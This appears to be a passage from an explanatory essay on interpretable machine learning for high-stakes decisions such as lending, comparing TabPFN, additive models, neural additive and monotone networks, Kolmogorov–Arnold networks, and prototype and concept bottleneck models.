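The best network on several of these data sets was TabPFNv2, which its developers pretrain on a huge number of artificial tables before using it on real data. A bank then gives it the records of past borrowers and a new applicant, and it predicts the applicant's outcome without further training. TabPFNv2 was limited to 10,000 past cases, but its successor handles far more. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the strongest version leads every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points on the TabArena benchmark. Such networks are also harder to explain as a whole, because a full explanation would have to include how each past borrower's record affects each new score.

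Additive models have improved too. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) used 300 data sets to test one with curves and pairwise surfaces. Without tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at classifying cases. They then removed whole regions of the input space from the training data and tested the model there, which resembles the change a bank faces when it moves into a new market. The model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method, on 18 of 22 data sets, but this experiment did not include neural networks.

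The most accurate additive models are not always easy to read. With 20 inputs, a model of this type has 20 curves and 190 surfaces. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that some of the surfaces bend sharply where there are no data. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the shapes EBM learns are too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. He restricts each surface to a single smooth hill or dip, and reports nearly the same accuracy as the more complicated models on six data sets. A supervisor who demands a model that people can understand may therefore have to accept a further loss of accuracy, even among models that count as interpretable.

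Rudin suggests barring firms from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Someone would then have to decide whether scores as close as 0.799 and 0.801 count as equal. Her weaker alternative would require a firm that uses a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, so that the supervisor could judge whether the gain in accuracy is worth the opacity.

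### Pixels, sounds and words

Rudin's claim about tables does not extend to raw images. The column "income" means the same for every applicant, but pixel 300 may show a cat's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next. A rule such as "it is a cat if pixel 300 is bright and pixel 412 is dark" is easy to apply, but nobody can say what it has to do with cats, and it stops working if the cat moves slightly. Rudin accepts that limiting a model to a few pixels is not a sensible way to make it interpretable.

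A simple formula over pixels would also be inaccurate. To find the outline of an object, a model has to detect edges. If pixels are either black or white, there is an edge between two neighbours when exactly one is white. No linear formula can reproduce this pattern, which is the same as the fraud network's. A tree can test both pixels, but edges can occur anywhere in the image, and a tree that checks for them everywhere soon becomes enormous. Even Frosst and Hinton's trees, in which every test weighed all the pixels, recognised printed letters far less reliably than networks did.

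Sound has the same problem. Speech recordings often contain 16,000 numbers per second. At that rate, starting a word a hundredth of a second later moves every part of it by 160 positions, so no single number in the recording stands for a particular sound.

A model that adds up a score for each word can handle simple jobs such as filtering spam, but it fails when words change each other's meaning. If "bad" scores −2 and "not" scores −1, then "not bad" scores −3, although it is mild praise. The modeller could give that pair its own score, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs, and the meaning of a sentence often depends on more than two words. For translating or writing text, no small rule or decision tree performs nearly as well as a neural network.

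For such data, a strict requirement to explain the whole model would forbid useful networks unless developers could make them more readable. Designers restrict the form of several kinds of network for this purpose, although the first three below are best suited to tables.

### Neural additive and monotone networks

A neural additive model, which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up one curve per input like the additive models above, but a separate small network produces each curve:

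score = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

To plot f₁, the analyst feeds a range of incomes into the first small network and draws its output against income. The analyst doesn't have to fix the other inputs, because this network never receives them. The analyst usually moves each curve up or down so that its average is zero, and adjusts c to compensate. The weights inside each small network are still unreadable, but nobody needs to read them, because the plot shows everything the network does. For a model with a few dozen inputs, the set of curves would meet a whole-model requirement. If the model chooses among several outcomes, each outcome needs its own set of curves. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes interpretability in such cases as a challenge even for fairly simple models.

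The cost is that the model cannot represent interactions. Take any additive model y = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) with two yes/no inputs. Whatever the curves look like,

y(0,0) + y(1,1) = y(0,1) + y(1,0)

because both sides equal 2c + f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1). The fraud network's outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the left side would be 0 and the right side 2. Converting the score into a decision with a threshold does not help either. Each input has only two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points, so the earlier proof for linear models applies here too. An interaction term solves the problem:

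y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The last term is −2 when both addresses are foreign and 0 otherwise. It fits in a grid with four cells, so a few such terms make the model only slightly harder to read.

Like the monotone networks described earlier, Chen and colleagues' additive model fixes the direction of an input's effect. One input is an external risk score, for which higher is better. The model adds 0.782 risk points if the score is below 64, 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81. Someone with a score of 33 gets all four amounts, and someone with 73 gets only the last two. Since none of the amounts is negative, a higher score cannot raise the risk.

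The restriction did not reduce accuracy on FICO's data. It would reduce accuracy where the true relationship changes direction, as when accident risk falls with a driver's age and later rises again. A monotone network alone would not meet a whole-model requirement, because a reader who knows the direction of every effect still does not know its size or how it depends on the other inputs. Even with Chen and colleagues' readable model, a supervisor may have to ask how someone else calculated the external risk score, because it summarises other risk markers.

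### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

An ordinary network has a number on each connection and a fixed activation function in each unit. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, each connection has a learned curve and each unit only adds. The name refers to a theorem from the 1950s by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. It states that any continuous function of n inputs, each with a limited range, can take the form

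f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Φ₀(s₀) + Φ₁(s₁) + … + Φ₂ₙ(s₂ₙ)

where each s is a sum of n curves, one for each input. The second layer of curves makes interactions possible. For the fraud network, one sum is enough:

s = x₁ + x₂, y = g(s)

The curve g rises from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1, then falls back to 0 at s = 2. Three plots, two of straight lines and one of g, describe the whole network exactly.

Larger Kolmogorov–Arnold networks quickly become hard to follow. With 20 inputs, ten hidden units and one output, there are 210 curves. Each second-layer curve takes as its input the sum of 20 first-layer curves, and that sum usually has no name. The theorem does not help, because the curves it guarantees can be too jagged to plot usefully. Training is also slow. Liu and colleagues reported that it usually took about ten times as long as for an ordinary network with the same number of adjustable values. A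 Kolmogorov–Arnold network would therefore pass a whole-model requirement if it is small or if its curves turn out to follow a recognisable formula, but not every network of this type would pass.

### Networks that use concepts and examples

For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with examples. In a network for identifying birds, a final layer stores typical parts of training images, such as the head or feathers of a particular species. The network measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble these examples and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on, though harder to train. A reader can see which examples contributed to the result and by how much. But the similarity scores still depend on the earlier layers, which are as opaque as before.

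A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates a set of concepts and bases its prediction only on them. In one of their examples, the first part of the model estimates medical findings, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint, from a knee x-ray. The second part uses only these findings to grade the severity of arthritis. If the second part is a short linear formula, a doctor can read it, correct a finding that looks wrong and see how the grade changes. The model was about as accurate as an ordinary network at grading knees, but somewhat less accurate at identifying birds.

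Experts have to choose the concepts and label them in the training images, which is expensive, and the model may lose useful information that none of the concepts covers. That information can also reach the formula unnoticed. If the first part outputs 0.62 for a bone spur instead of yes or no, the decimals may encode other facts about the image, and then the formula doesn't mean quite what it appears to.

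The second part of such a model could pass a whole-model requirement, but the first part is an ordinary network. Rudin mentions a network for chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which showed what equipment the hospital had used. A concept bottleneck model could make the same mistake when deciding whether there is a bone spur, and its formula would include only the spur. The bottleneck makes the mistake easier to catch, though, because doctors can check the model's findings against their own.
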